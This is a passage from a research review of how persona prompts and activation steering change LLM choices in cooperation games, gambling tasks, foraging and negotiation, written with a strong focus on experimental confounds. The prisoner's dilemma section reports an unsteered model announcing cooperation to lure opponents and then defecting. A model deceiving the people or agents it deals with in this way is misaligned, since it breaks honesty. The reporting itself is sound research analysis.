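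Even a clear fit would not rule out obedience, because models also follow orders differently in different situations. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to make at least 60% of its actions a certain type, such as reading. For each order, the share of that action still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points from story to story.

The third kind of evidence is that an effect survives rewording. In a small test on a subset of ten cases, the autocratic and avoidant chairs were given the same rules in different words. The autocratic persona raised immediate operations by 50 points and the avoidant one lowered them by 50, compared with 37 and 57 points originally. This shows that the effects did not depend on a few particular words, but the reworded prompts were still rules of conduct, so the model may have been obeying them rather than expressing a trait. A weaker effect after rewording would be just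 as ambiguous, because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning, as the milder bargaining prompt probably did. It would help to use several paraphrases and have human raters confirm, before the experiment, that they all describe the same trait to the same degree.

Fine-tuning offers a way to hold the instruction constant, as Liu and colleagues did when they gave trained and untrained models the same prompt. With prompts alone, the most that an experiment can show is that a model plays a character broadly, consistently and with some sense of the situation. That would still be a much stronger result than most persona studies have reported, and several inexpensive controls would bring an experiment closer to it:

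| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the trait without words for the available choices | Lexical leakage | Acting out a character |
| Order the same outcome directly and compare each step | That particular order | Other implied orders |
| Use polite versions of the trait, and hostile words unrelated to it | A general reaction to hostility | Differences in meaning between versions |
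| Disguise the experiment, leave out its name or give a wrong one | Recognition | Differences in difficulty |
| Count choices instead of rating transcripts | A judge that rewards tone | Why the choice changed |
| Add an unrelated persona, such as a punctual one | An effect of having any persona | Stereotypes about the trait |

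## Cooperation and sharing in games

Agreeableness is the trait most likely to affect cooperation, but cooperation is also where it is hardest to avoid using the same words in the persona and the game. Psychologists define agreeable people partly as cooperative, and one of the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma is usually called "cooperate". An agent that cooperates whatever its opponent does may only be matching a word in its persona to a word in the rules. Word matching is a less likely explanation if the agent's moves depend on its opponent's.

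### Steering toward agreeableness

Activation steering can induce a trait without describing it in the game's prompt. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, used this method on Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter open model from 2024. They made a vector for each Big Five trait from contrasting prompts that described the model's personality as 100% or 0% of that trait. They then steered the model toward or away from the trait at a strength of 3.5 and had it play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas.

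The payoffs were years in prison, so lower numbers were better. Players served one year each if both cooperated and three each if both defected. If only one defected, that player went free and the other served five years.

In the first experiment, the opponent always cooperated, always defected or moved at random. The table shows median rates:

| Measure | Unsteered | High agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
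| Cooperation with an opponent who always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperation after a random opponent returns to cooperating | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defection in response to a random opponent's defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The unsteered model typically answered a defection with a defection and did not forgive an opponent who went back to cooperating. The agreeable version cooperated with the random opponent about three-quarters of the time in both situations, so it reacted little to individual moves. But it cooperated less with an opponent who never cooperated, so it was not following a completely fixed rule.

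High conscientiousness and high openness also made the model more cooperative, reducing its median rate of unprovoked defection to zero, as high agreeableness did. The conscientiousness result is notable because cooperation is not part of that trait's usual definition. Sample responses under high agreeableness praised "kindness and harmony", while those under high conscientiousness favored a consistent strategy. A response under high conscientiousness also described a five-year sentence as extremely favorable for the prisoner serving it, so the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. Ong and colleagues did not report tests with random vectors or with different names for the moves, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model, or from an association between "agreeableness" and the word "cooperate".

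### Joint and personal payoffs

When two agreeable copies of Mistral-Nemo played each other, they served 60% fewer years between them than unsteered copies did. A pair's total over ten rounds could range from 20 years, if both always cooperated, to 60, if both always defected. A 60% reduction is therefore possible only if the unsteered pair served at least 50 years. The agreeable pair must have served between 20 and 24, so they cooperated in nearly every round.

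Agreeable and conscientious players also had the worst personal results. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who cooperates is sentenced to five years instead of three. At a cooperation rate of 0.44, that adds about nine years over ten rounds.

The personal score exaggerates this disadvantage because it is the difference between a player's own sentence and the opponent's. Two players who always cooperate serve 10 years each and two who always defect serve 30 each, but all four score zero. An agreeable agent is worse off only if its losses to partners who exploit it outweigh its gains from partners who cooperate.

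Agreeableness also seemed to make the model more honest. In a second experiment, the players announced their moves before making them. The unsteered model's announcement differed from its move in a median of 70% of rounds. With high agreeableness the rate was 0% or 10%, depending on the opponent, and with high conscientiousness it was 10% or 20%.

The apparent increase in honesty may not be separate from the increase in cooperation. In a sample response, the unsteered model said it would cooperate, in order to lure its opponent into cooperating, and then defected. If steering makes such a model cooperate, the same announcement becomes true. A better test of honesty would look only at rounds in which the model planned to defect and check whether it admitted this.

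Mistral-Nemo lied to both opponents at similar rates, even though a false promise to cooperate worked against only one of them, which is another sign of fixed habits. Under the rules Ong and colleagues published, the "altruistic" opponent always ended up making the move Mistral-Nemo had announced, while the "selfish" one always defected.

### When wording and choices come apart

Dividing money allows a finer measurement than choosing between two moves. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward and away from altruism and had it play six games. In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. Its offers also rose in the ultimatum game and in an "apology" game, where it could compensate a partner for an earlier loss.

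Steering away from altruism had little effect on these amounts. Offers fell slightly as the steering strength moved to −2, but rose again at stronger negative values in the dictator and ultimatum games. The effect may have been weak because the model's ordinary answers already rated about as low on altruism as its answers under selfish instructions, which left little room for it to become more selfish, but this would not explain why offers rose again.

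The model's vocabulary changed much more consistently. In the dictator game, it used the word "utility" 0.2 times per answer without steering and 1.5 times at a strength of −3. So it sounded more calculating even at strengths where its offers had started to rise.

With forgiveness, the mismatch ran the other way. Sun and Zhang made a second vector and tested it in situations where a partner had behaved badly. As they increased the strength, GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers as more forgiving, but several of the choices became less so:

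- In a trust game with a partner who had previously returned nothing, the model sent less money. It described a transfer of about $30 as a cautious way of "rebuilding confidence".
- In a punishment game, a partner had taken $15 more than a fair share, and the model could pay $5 to make the partner lose $15. It became more willing to punish.
- When choosing a partner for a trust game, it also became less forgiving of a bad record. This is weaker evidence, because avoiding someone who cheated other players in eight of ten games is sensible even for a forgiving person.

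This is the clearest case of the model's wording not matching its decisions. It could sound more selfish without giving less, and sound more forgiving while acting less forgiving. The ratings alone would have suggested that the forgiveness vector worked. It may have failed because the text behind it dealt with restoring broken trust, which may have evoked careful, gradual repair as much as immediate, full forgiveness.

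Strong steering also made answers less coherent, and the model's reasoning sometimes contradicted its final choice. This may partly explain the reversal for altruism, but it is less likely to explain the forgiveness results, because Sun and Zhang kept the steering strength between −3 and 3 to avoid the worst of these problems.

The altruism vector came from answers to 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving, written under instructions to favor helping others even at a cost in money. Those answers overlap in wording with the dictator game, and giving away dollars in the game is similar to the behavior they describe. The games also can't show whether a steered model adapts to its partner, because each was a single decision and any earlier betrayal was only part of the description. The results are therefore stated choices.

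Sun and Zhang made separate vectors for expecting altruism or forgiveness from other people, and these changed the model's predictions about a partner more than the original vectors did. This matters for interpreting cooperation in general, since a player might send money in a trust game because it cares about the partner or because it expects a good return. A trait label such as "trusting" could affect either motive.

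Prompts can produce a similar gap between explanations and choices. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models one of five levels of selfishness in an ultimatum game over €40. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping €32. The share choosing the even split fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish. The least selfish persona was told to prioritize "fairness and cooperation over personal gain", which comes close to telling the model to choose the even split.

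Responders always faced an offer of €8, and the persona affected their decisions less. Average acceptance was 69% at the lowest level of selfishness, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the highest. As the assigned selfishness rose, responders still steadily explained their choices less in terms of fairness and more in terms of gain.

Average acceptance varied by 23 points, although Ferraz and colleagues describe it as flat, and models differed widely. Five accepted every offer, while others became either more accepting or less accepting as selfishness rose. It is also unclear what a selfish responder should do. Accepting €8 is better than getting nothing, but the most selfish persona was also "willing to inflict harm", and rejecting the offer costs the proposer €32. When the researchers gave five of the models prompts that spelled out what each level meant for payoffs in each role, acceptance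 did rise with selfishness, but those prompts had already made much of the connection between the trait and the choice.

### Which prompted traits change cooperation

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning. They measured each model's Big Five scores, then put those scores in the prompt with one at a time changed to 1 or 5, the ends of the scale. With these prompts, the models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed opponents.

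Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With an agreeableness score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in 0% of rounds against every opponent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also cooperated less. With a score of 5, GPT-4o cooperated more, even with opponents that always defected or defected at random. GPT-5's cooperation with those two opponents rose less. The other four traits made little difference, though GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated slightly less when extraversion was low.

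The prompt's wording could explain this pattern. The prompt defined a score of 5 for agreeableness as "highly cooperative and trusting" and a 1 as "strongly prioritizing self-interest". The descriptions of the other traits mention neither cooperation nor self-interest. High conscientiousness, for example, meant being organized and disciplined, and it barely affected play. Steering toward conscientiousness had made Mistral-Nemo more cooperative, but that comparison is only suggestive because the models differ. Sakai and colleagues could have tested whether the wording mattered by renaming the moves or by describing agreeableness without the word "cooperative".

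The same problem affects another of their findings. Telling the models their own measured scores, unaltered, either increased cooperation or left it unchanged. All three models had scored between 4.2 and 4.3 for agreeableness, so the prompt told them that they were "generally cooperative and trusting", which is as much a new instruction as a reminder of an existing personality.

Qiu has stronger controls in *NetworkGames*, because the Feeling types still cooperated more when the prompt gave only the name of the type. These are the cooperation rates when agents with full descriptions played each other in pairs for 20 rounds:

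| Model | Thinking types | Feeling types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.7% | 76.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.1% | 57.8% | 29.9% |

A small Qwen 2.5 model cooperated in 27.8% of rounds overall, with a smaller but still significant gap between the two groups. In Llama, introverted types cooperated slightly more than extraverted ones (51.8% and 46.2%), and the other two Myers–Briggs distinctions made no significant difference. When neither player had a type, Llama cooperated only 7.4% of the time. Even with Thinking personas, it cooperated about three times as often.

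Qiu's scoring method may have added some error. The agents typically explained themselves before choosing, even though the prompt told them not to, and Qiu counted the first valid COOPERATE or DEFECT in the answer. An agent that discussed cooperating and then chose to defect could count as a cooperator.

Changing the names of the moves removes the most obvious overlap. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma payoffs but called the moves Split and Steal. Four open models played 20 Portuguese characters in 15-round games against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no assigned personality. The two players talked before each move. Both chose Split in about 74% of rounds, and one chose Steal while the other chose Split in fewer than 11%.

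Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently. Self-interested and "Analytical" characters exploited the opponent most often. Leon and colleagues associate the Analytical group with high openness, but its only two characters are an emotionally detached woman and a student who likes to gamble for large rewards, so the group's results reveal little about the effects of curiosity or imagination. Some of the other descriptions nearly determine the move. Miguel, for example, refuses to take advantage of anyone, even if he loses by it.

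Cooperation also depended on the model. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B chose Split in every round of most games, while two Gemma models varied more. The experiment had 160 games, one for each combination of character, model and temperature (two settings). With so few games, differences between individual characters could easily be due to chance.

### Responding to an opponent or following a rule

The least agreeable GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents in Sakai and colleagues' study clearly followed a fixed rule: they always defected. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so we can work out what that rule earns over ten rounds:

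| Opponent | Always defecting | Always cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 | 30 |
| Always defects | 10 | 0 |
| Moves at random | about 30 | about 15 |
| Tit for tat: starts by cooperating, then copies the agent's last move | 14 | 30 |
| Grim trigger: cooperates until the agent defects, then always defects | 14 | 30 |

An agent that prioritized self-interest would cooperate with the last two opponents, at least until the final round. GPT-5 without a persona often cooperated until the final round and then defected, which earns 32 points against either opponent. Agents given the low-agreeableness prompt instead used a strategy that earns less than half as much. They played a competitive character, even though this went against the self-interest that the prompt also asked for.

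Sakai and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in June 2026. According to *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026), that version concludes that the models "did not exhibit clearly exploitative behavior", possibly because of safety training. This is hard to reconcile with the low-agreeableness results, because defecting ten times against an opponent who always cooperates gives the agent 50 points and the opponent none.

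With high agreeableness, cooperation depended more on how the opponent played, especially in GPT-5, which cooperated less than GPT-4o with opponents who did not reciprocate. Sakai and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models can be cooperative without being so easy to exploit. Three models from one company are weak evidence for a trend, but the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is easy to interpret because the opponents' strategies were fixed.

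Qiu tested for reciprocity by hiding the record of earlier moves. Llama's cooperation rate hardly changed, from 49.0% to 49.3%, and Qiu concludes that personality drove the agents more than reciprocity did. But agents that respond in kind might cooperate just as often as agents that ignore each other's moves, only in different rounds, and an average would not show the difference.

The payoffs make it possible to check this. If c is the cooperation rate and m is the average number of points per player per round, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated is

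y = 1 + 3c − m

When agents could see the record, their cooperation rate was 0.490 and their mean payoff was 2.168, which implies that both players cooperated in 30% of rounds. When they couldn't, the cooperation rate was 0.493 and the mean payoff was 2.217, which implies 26%. Two players who ignored each other would both cooperate in about 24% of rounds. The agents therefore matched each other's moves slightly more often when they could see the record, though a difference this small could be noise. Qiu's conclusion that these agents mostly followed the habits of their type seems broadly right.

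Agents cooperated more when they were told how their neighbors had behaved. Qiu connected 50 agents in networks and told each one what share of its neighbors had cooperated in the previous round. Both agents cooperated on 37% to 48% of connections, depending on the shape of the network. Without that information, this fell to between 23% and 25%, even though agents could still see their history with each partner.

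A few agents could also change the result for the whole network. Qiu gave the five best-connected agents either the sociable, caring ESFJ type or the commanding ENTJ type. Mutual cooperation was 67.5% with ESFJ agents in those positions, 28.0% with ENTJ agents and 43.8% with a random mix. The order was the same in two other randomly generated networks, but in one of them the ESFJ agents raised cooperation only from 49.2% to 54.8%. Some of this effect is automatic because well-connected agents take part in many of the interactions. The ESFJ description is also among those that include "Value harmony and cooperation".

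The split-or-steal games provide less evidence about reciprocity. Leon and colleagues classified every game by strategy and labeled most of the Phi-4 and Ministral games "Always Split". But an agent using tit for tat or grim trigger would also split every time if its opponent never stole, so the label doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a steal.

Their label for grim trigger is also too broad. The published rule requires that the agent opened with Split and that, after some Steal by the opponent, it stole in every remaining round. If the opponent steals in the last round, no rounds remain to check, so any agent that opened with Split and stole at least once gets the label.

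The opponent had no set strategy either, and Ministral often revealed its decision at the end of its message, before GPT-4.1 mini had chosen. Cooperation could therefore result from the persona, the opponent or their conversation. Leon and colleagues recommend fixing the opponent's strategy in future experiments. An opponent that steals in rounds chosen in advance would show which agents retaliate, which forgive and which keep splitting regardless.

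## Risk-taking, gambling and investment choices

A gamble has no other player, so words such as "kind" and "cooperative" don't indicate which option to choose. The choice is still hard to interpret because a model may take a risk because it prefers to or because it misjudges what the gamble is worth. To tell these apart, researchers need to know both what the gamble pays on average and how much it is worth to the chooser.

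### Certainty equivalents and prospect theory

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that someone finds as good as the gamble. A 90% chance of $100 pays $90 on average, which is its expected value. Someone whose certainty equivalent for this gamble is $90 is risk-neutral, someone with a lower one is risk-averse, and someone with a higher one is risk-seeking.

Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people arrive at these amounts. It has a value function for money:

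v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

If α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, which makes people cautious with gains. If β is below 1, each extra dollar lost hurts less, so people gamble to avoid a sure loss. If λ is above 1, losses count more than equal gains. A second function turns probabilities into the weights people give them:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

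If γ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman's median values were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ with gains. For a 90% chance of $100, these give:

1. Value of the prize: 100^0.88 = 57.5
2. Weight of the 90% chance: w(0.9) = 0.712
3. Value of the gamble: 0.712 × 57.5 ≈ 41
4. Sure amount with the same value: 41^(1/0.88) ≈ $68

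Most of the $22 discount comes from how this person weights probabilities. With accurate probabilities and the same α, the gamble would be worth about $89 to them. The weighting also makes unlikely wins attractive. A 5% chance of $100 has an expected value of $5, but this person values it at about $10.

### Big Five prompts and GPT-4o

In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, researchers at the British bank NatWest and University College London asked GPT-4o what sure amount it would accept instead of each gamble, and fitted these functions to its answers. Without a persona, the model was close to risk-neutral. It valued a 5% chance of $100 at $5 and a 95% chance at $95, while the median answers of the 25 graduate students in the 1992 study were $14 and $78. But the prompt told GPT-4o to think step by step and give a reason before its answer, so it may have just calculated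 the expected value.

The researchers then used the adjective method to induce one Big Five trait at a time, at five levels. The table shows how the level of each trait correlated with the fitted parameters. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Fitted parameter | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (higher: more risk-taking with gains) | 0.63* | −0.25 | 0.28* | 0.04 | 0.01 |
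| β (higher: less risk-taking with losses) | 0.44* | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| λ (higher: more loss-averse) | −0.55* | −0.30* | −0.46* | −0.68* | 0.37* |

Openness had the strongest correlations with α and β. The direction of these correlations matches an earlier study of people, in which open participants took more risks with gains and fewer with losses. Agreeableness mattered most for loss aversion. It made the model less loss-averse, even though agreeable people tend to take fewer risks. The researchers conclude that neuroticism had no influence on risk-taking, but in their results it raised loss aversion, as one might expect from an anxious character.

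The openness result may partly reflect how accurately GPT-4o calculated. No prompt made it risk-seeking with gains or risk-averse with losses, so higher openness only brought it closer to neutral. The adjectives for high openness include "intelligent" and "analytical", and those for low openness include "unintelligent" and "unanalytical". A model playing an extremely unanalytical person might calculate badly on purpose, and α and β would both move toward 1 as its calculations improved. Repeating the test without those adjectives would show how much of the effect depends on them.

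In their list of contributions, the researchers write that the older GPT-4-Turbo "does generalise" the relationship between personality and risk, but they call its generalization inconsistent in the abstract and report in the results that it contradicts the human pattern. The fitted slopes support the last statement. With each level of openness, α fell by 0.096 and β by 0.092 in GPT-4-Turbo, while in GPT-4o they rose by 0.039 and 0.052. The list of contributions is probably missing the word "not".

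### Rich and poor personas at a slot machine

When the odds are hidden, a model can't calculate the expected value and has to learn from results. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds. In each round it could choose a bet or stop for good. Each persona played 150 sessions:

| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
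|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 |

The averages understate how differently the agents behaved, because they include the round in which an agent stopped. The published counts imply that the rich agents placed a total of 16 bets across all 150 sessions. The poor agents seem to have chosen to stop in only about five sessions, and presumably reached the 50-round limit or ran out of money in the rest.

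This gap can't be attributed to wealth or social class, because each persona also came with a goal about risk. A slot machine is obviously an unnecessary risk, so an agent told to avoid such risks would probably refuse to play whatever its balance. The poor agents labeled their strategy "risk-seeking" in about 85% of rounds. Dubedy cites this as one of the details the prompts did not prescribe, but the label closely paraphrases the prompt's phrase "take calculated risks". Testing every balance with every goal, in nine combinations instead of three, would separate the two effects.

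Dubedy interprets the results as a reproduction of prospect theory, arguing that the poor persona takes risks because it is in the domain of losses. But in the theory, a loss is a drop below a reference point, which is often what the person has now, so an agent that starts with $50 hasn't lost anything yet. The explanation works only if the model compared its $50 with a higher amount. The goal of improving its finances could have prompted that comparison.

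Continuing to play was also a bad way to make money. All three machines paid double the bet on a win. The chance of winning was 50% on one and 35% on another. On the third, it started at 40% and rose by five points after each consecutive loss, up to 80%. If the chance returns to 40% after a win, someone who always bets the same amount on the third machine wins only about 45% of rounds and loses money, although Dubedy describes it as profitable for patient players. A player would have to bet more after several losses to come out ahead, but the poor agents kept their bets fairly steady.

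The agents may not have noticed the odds. GPT-4.1 rated each machine's fairness from 0 to 100, and its average ratings for the 50% and 35% machines differed by less than six points. The poor agents' risk ratings hardly changed from the first round to the last. These ratings were also an unreliable guide to the bets, since the poor agents bet less in rounds they rated as riskier. Their long sessions could therefore reflect obedience to the goal, a willingness to gamble or a failure to learn.

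### Gambles with equal expected losses

A better design removes any financial reason to prefer one gamble to another. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, offered models three losing gambles and a safe exit that ended the game. For a $10 investment, the options were:

| Option | Chance of winning | Payout | Average payout | Standard deviation |
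|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exit | 100% | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Low variance | 50% | $18 | $9 | $9 |
| Middle variance | 25% | $36 | $9 | $15.60 |
| High variance | 10% | $90 | $9 | $27 |

A model that maximizes its average payout should leave. If it stays, it may have miscalculated or may have a preference for gambling. But if it chooses the 10% gamble over the 50% gamble, expected value can't explain the choice, because both lose $1 on average. Its choice among the gambles therefore gives separate information about its preference for variance, or how widely the outcomes are spread. All three gambles have the same average loss in the tests of open models. For the commercial models, Lee and colleagues report equal losses only for the lowest- and highest-variance gambles.

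The design can't rule out a distorted view of probability. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the three gambles would be worth about $6.70, $8.80 and $13.30 if the $10 is treated as already spent. Someone with those parameters would choose the long shot over the safe $10 because a 10% chance feels like more than 10%, even though the value function alone would make them cautious with gains.

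The six models, all small or old by late-2026 standards, differed widely in how often they chose risky gambles. When not told to set a target, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the highest-variance gamble 88% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 1% for Gemma 2 9B. Telling the models to set their own target raised the overall share of these choices from 26–32% to 38–42%. The share of games ending in bankruptcy rose from about 19% to 36%. The exact shares for the two GPT models are unreliable because many of their replies were cut off, but the increase also appeared in their complete replies.

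A target can make the high-variance gamble a sensible choice. If a model has $10, wants $90 and invests everything each time, a single win on the 10% gamble is enough. With the 50% gamble it needs four wins in a row, which happens only 6.25% of the time. A model told to reach a target may therefore choose the 10% gamble even if it has no preference for variance, and so could a model given a persona that includes a financial goal. This can't fully explain the results, because by a strict count the models raised their targets during play in 25% to 37% of the games with a goal prompt.

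To test for miscalculation more directly, Lee and colleagues told the models that a slot machine game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was the best choice on average. Players of this game also lost an average of 10% of each bet. When models could choose their own bets, the added information cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 15% to 0% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 82% to 47% for Llama 3.1 8B. Missing or unused information could explain most of the gambling by Gemini and Gemma, but Llama often kept betting even after being told that stopping was best.

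The rules of the game also had a large effect. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it chose one bet size at the start, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round, even though its average bet was smaller in that last condition. None of these conditions changed its persona. Lee and colleagues did not test personality prompts, but combining the equal-loss gambles with the openness adjectives would show whether those adjectives change a model's preference for variance or only its arithmetic.

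### Steering with a model's own choices

Steering vectors usually come from text about a trait. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, instead built theirs from the gambles that Gemma 2 9B preferred:

1. The model chooses between two gambles with possible prizes of $0, $50 and $100. The chosen gamble stays, and a random one replaces the other. Over 3,000 choices, the gambles that the model prefers remain more often, which gives an estimate of how much it likes each one.
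2. The model reads each gamble and describes its appeal in one word, while the researchers record its activations.
3. A regression finds the direction in the activations that best predicts the preferences from step 1. This direction is the steering vector.

The researchers made a second vector from the model's certainty equivalents, and a third from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety". They tested all three on four choices, including one between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. Both vectors based on the model's own decisions made it more or less willing to gamble, depending on the steering direction. The vector based on words had little effect on its choices.

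The vectors from the model's decisions also changed its ratings of how risky 150 real activities were, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses. They changed how it completed sentences too. When steered toward risk, it described stealing a cable TV connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

This carry-over is weaker evidence of a general risk preference than it appears. The vector from step 3 worked best at layer 39 for choices but at layer 8 for ratings, and the researchers picked each layer using the same test they reported results on. At layer 10, the vectors from the two kinds of decision were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04, although both were supposed to represent risk preference. The vectors may also represent how appealing something is, since a model can prefer a gamble because it pays more. A vector that makes everything seem more appealing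 could produce both riskier choices and milder views of theft.

Lee and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing rounds in which a model made unusually large bets with rounds in which it made unusually small ones at a similar balance and stage of the game. Removing the resulting direction reduced Gemma 2 9B's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding the direction raised bets more than adding random directions of the same size.

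The researchers also tested whether directions built on one task affected behavior on others. In Gemma, seven of ten combinations changed behavior as predicted, one short of the researchers' preset passing mark of eight. But some of the correct predictions were that a direction would have opposite effects on two tasks. For example, the direction that made the model bet more on the slot machine made it choose fewer risky investments. A single appetite for risk would have changed both the same way, so being able to control betting with this direction doesn't mean being able to control risk-taking in general.

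### Learning about danger and adjusting to a partner

Okada and colleagues tested risk-taking over a longer series of decisions, using a foraging game from an earlier study of people. Agents based on Llama 3.3 70B chose among nine locations. Location 1 gave 1 point, location 2 gave 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. If a predator attacked, the agent lost 10 points instead, and attacks were more likely at the locations with higher rewards. The agents had to learn the chances of an attack from a record of their earlier rounds, and they answered with a single digit and no written reasoning.

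The table covers the second half of 120 rounds played alone:

| Group | Average location | Rounds with an attack | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Averse" persona | 3.11 | 14.5% | 7.7 |
| No persona | 4.26 | 23.8% | 11.6 |
| Neutral persona | 4.45 | 26.6% | 12.1 |
| Humans | 4.94 | 32.7% | 11.4 |
| Risky persona | 7.18 | 58.1% | 14.7 |

The agents learned something about the danger. Without a persona, their average location was 5.01 when they faced the less dangerous of two predators and 3.49 when they faced the more dangerous one. People made a similar adjustment, from 5.66 to 4.23.

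Taking risks was the better strategy in this game, because the rewards at the far locations were much larger than the loss from an attack. Yet the "averse" agents, whose assigned persona was to seek the highest average payoff, earned the least of any group. They may have visited the better locations too rarely to learn that the risk was worthwhile, in which case their low earnings would reflect a failure to learn rather than a preference for safety.

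The agents then played 60 rounds in pairs. Each one predicted its partner's choice and made its own, and both ended up at the midpoint, sharing the outcome equally. Okada and colleagues compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game. In both groups, partners moved toward each other, but a different partner did most of the moving. The regression results imply these average shifts, in locations:

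| | Shift by the more cautious partner | Shift by the bolder partner |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Agents | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The cautious agents may have moved forward to earn more points rather than because of their partners, since going further forward usually earned more. Pairing raised the agents' rewards by 2.4 points per round, compared with 1.4 for people. The round-by-round behavior also suggests the agents were less attentive to each other than people were. For each location that separated them from their partner, people moved about 0.37 of a location closer in the next round, while agents moved only 0.08. People also tended to respond to a partner's latest move with a complementary one, but the agents showed no clear response.

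The personas may have contributed to this difference. They created larger gaps between partners than there usually were between people. Okada and colleagues also suggest that the personas made the agents' choices more predictable, so there was less uncertainty to resolve by watching a partner. The study also used only one model.

After each round, the players divided the credit or blame. The more cautious people claimed 47% of the credit for a success but accepted only 30% of the blame for an attack. The more cautious agents took 43% of each, and agents overall chose an equal split in 74% of rounds. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences showed less of this self-serving bias. Among agents, this link was weaker and no longer significant after controlling for the distance between partners, so an agent's judgment of who deserved the blame was a poor guide to its willingness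 to compromise.

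## Concessions and outcomes in negotiation

An agent's messages can affect the result of a negotiation almost as directly as its offers. A friendly message may persuade the other side to accept a price it would otherwise have refused. A persona that changes only an agent's tone could therefore change how many deals it makes, so researchers need to record offers as well as deals.

### What to measure

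Suppose a seller lists a bicycle at $100 and would rather keep it than take less than $50. Researchers can measure:

- The opening offer, which is the first price the agent names.
- The size and timing of concessions. A seller who opens at $100 and drops to $80 has conceded $20, or 40% of the distance to its limit.
- The agreement rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in a deal.
- The agent's own share. A sale at $80 gains the seller $30.
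- The joint gain, which is both sides' gains added together. If the buyer would have paid up to $90, the buyer gains $10 and the joint gain is $40.

Now suppose five buyers would pay up to $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100. Each seller in the table names one price and sticks to it:

| Seller | Price | Deals | Gain per deal | Average gain per negotiation | Total joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | $100 | 1 | $50 | $10 | $50 |
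| Firm | $80 | 3 | $30 | $18 | $120 |
| Warm | $60 | 5 | $10 | $10 | $150 |

The warm seller makes five times as many deals as the hard one but earns a fifth as much on each, so both earn the same average per negotiation. The hard seller would rank first in a study that measured only average earnings per completed deal, and last in one that measured only the agreement rate. The example assumes that warmth means a lower price. If friendly wording alone won over reluctant buyers, a seller could make more deals without lowering the price.

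### Bargaining over one price

The early experiments found much the same pattern for agreeableness. Huang and Hadfi (2024), in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents haggle over 60 products from Craigslist listings, in 1,499 dialogues. Each agent had a random level of all five Big Five traits, described with three adjectives per trait. A separate model read the messages and extracted the prices. They calculated the seller's gain as

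u(p) = (p − seller's limit) / (listing price − seller's limit)

which gives 0.6 for the bicycle sold at $80. The buyer's formula is the mirror image. The table shows how agreeableness correlated with the results in GPT-4 and in Llama 3 70B:

| Measure | GPT-4 sellers | GPT-4 buyers | Llama sellers | Llama buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | −0.26 | −0.06 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| Reaching a deal | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
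| Number of rounds | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Agreeable agents settled faster and on worse terms. The correlations are weak, and even one of −0.26 corresponds to only about 7% of the variance. All are statistically significant except the one for deals by Llama buyers. The other traits mattered less. Conscientious GPT-4 sellers earned somewhat more (a correlation of 0.13), but conscientious Llama sellers did not (0.03). For GPT-3.5, Huang and Hadfi write that they found no significant correlations, but they mark several as significant in their results, including lower gains for agreeable buyers.

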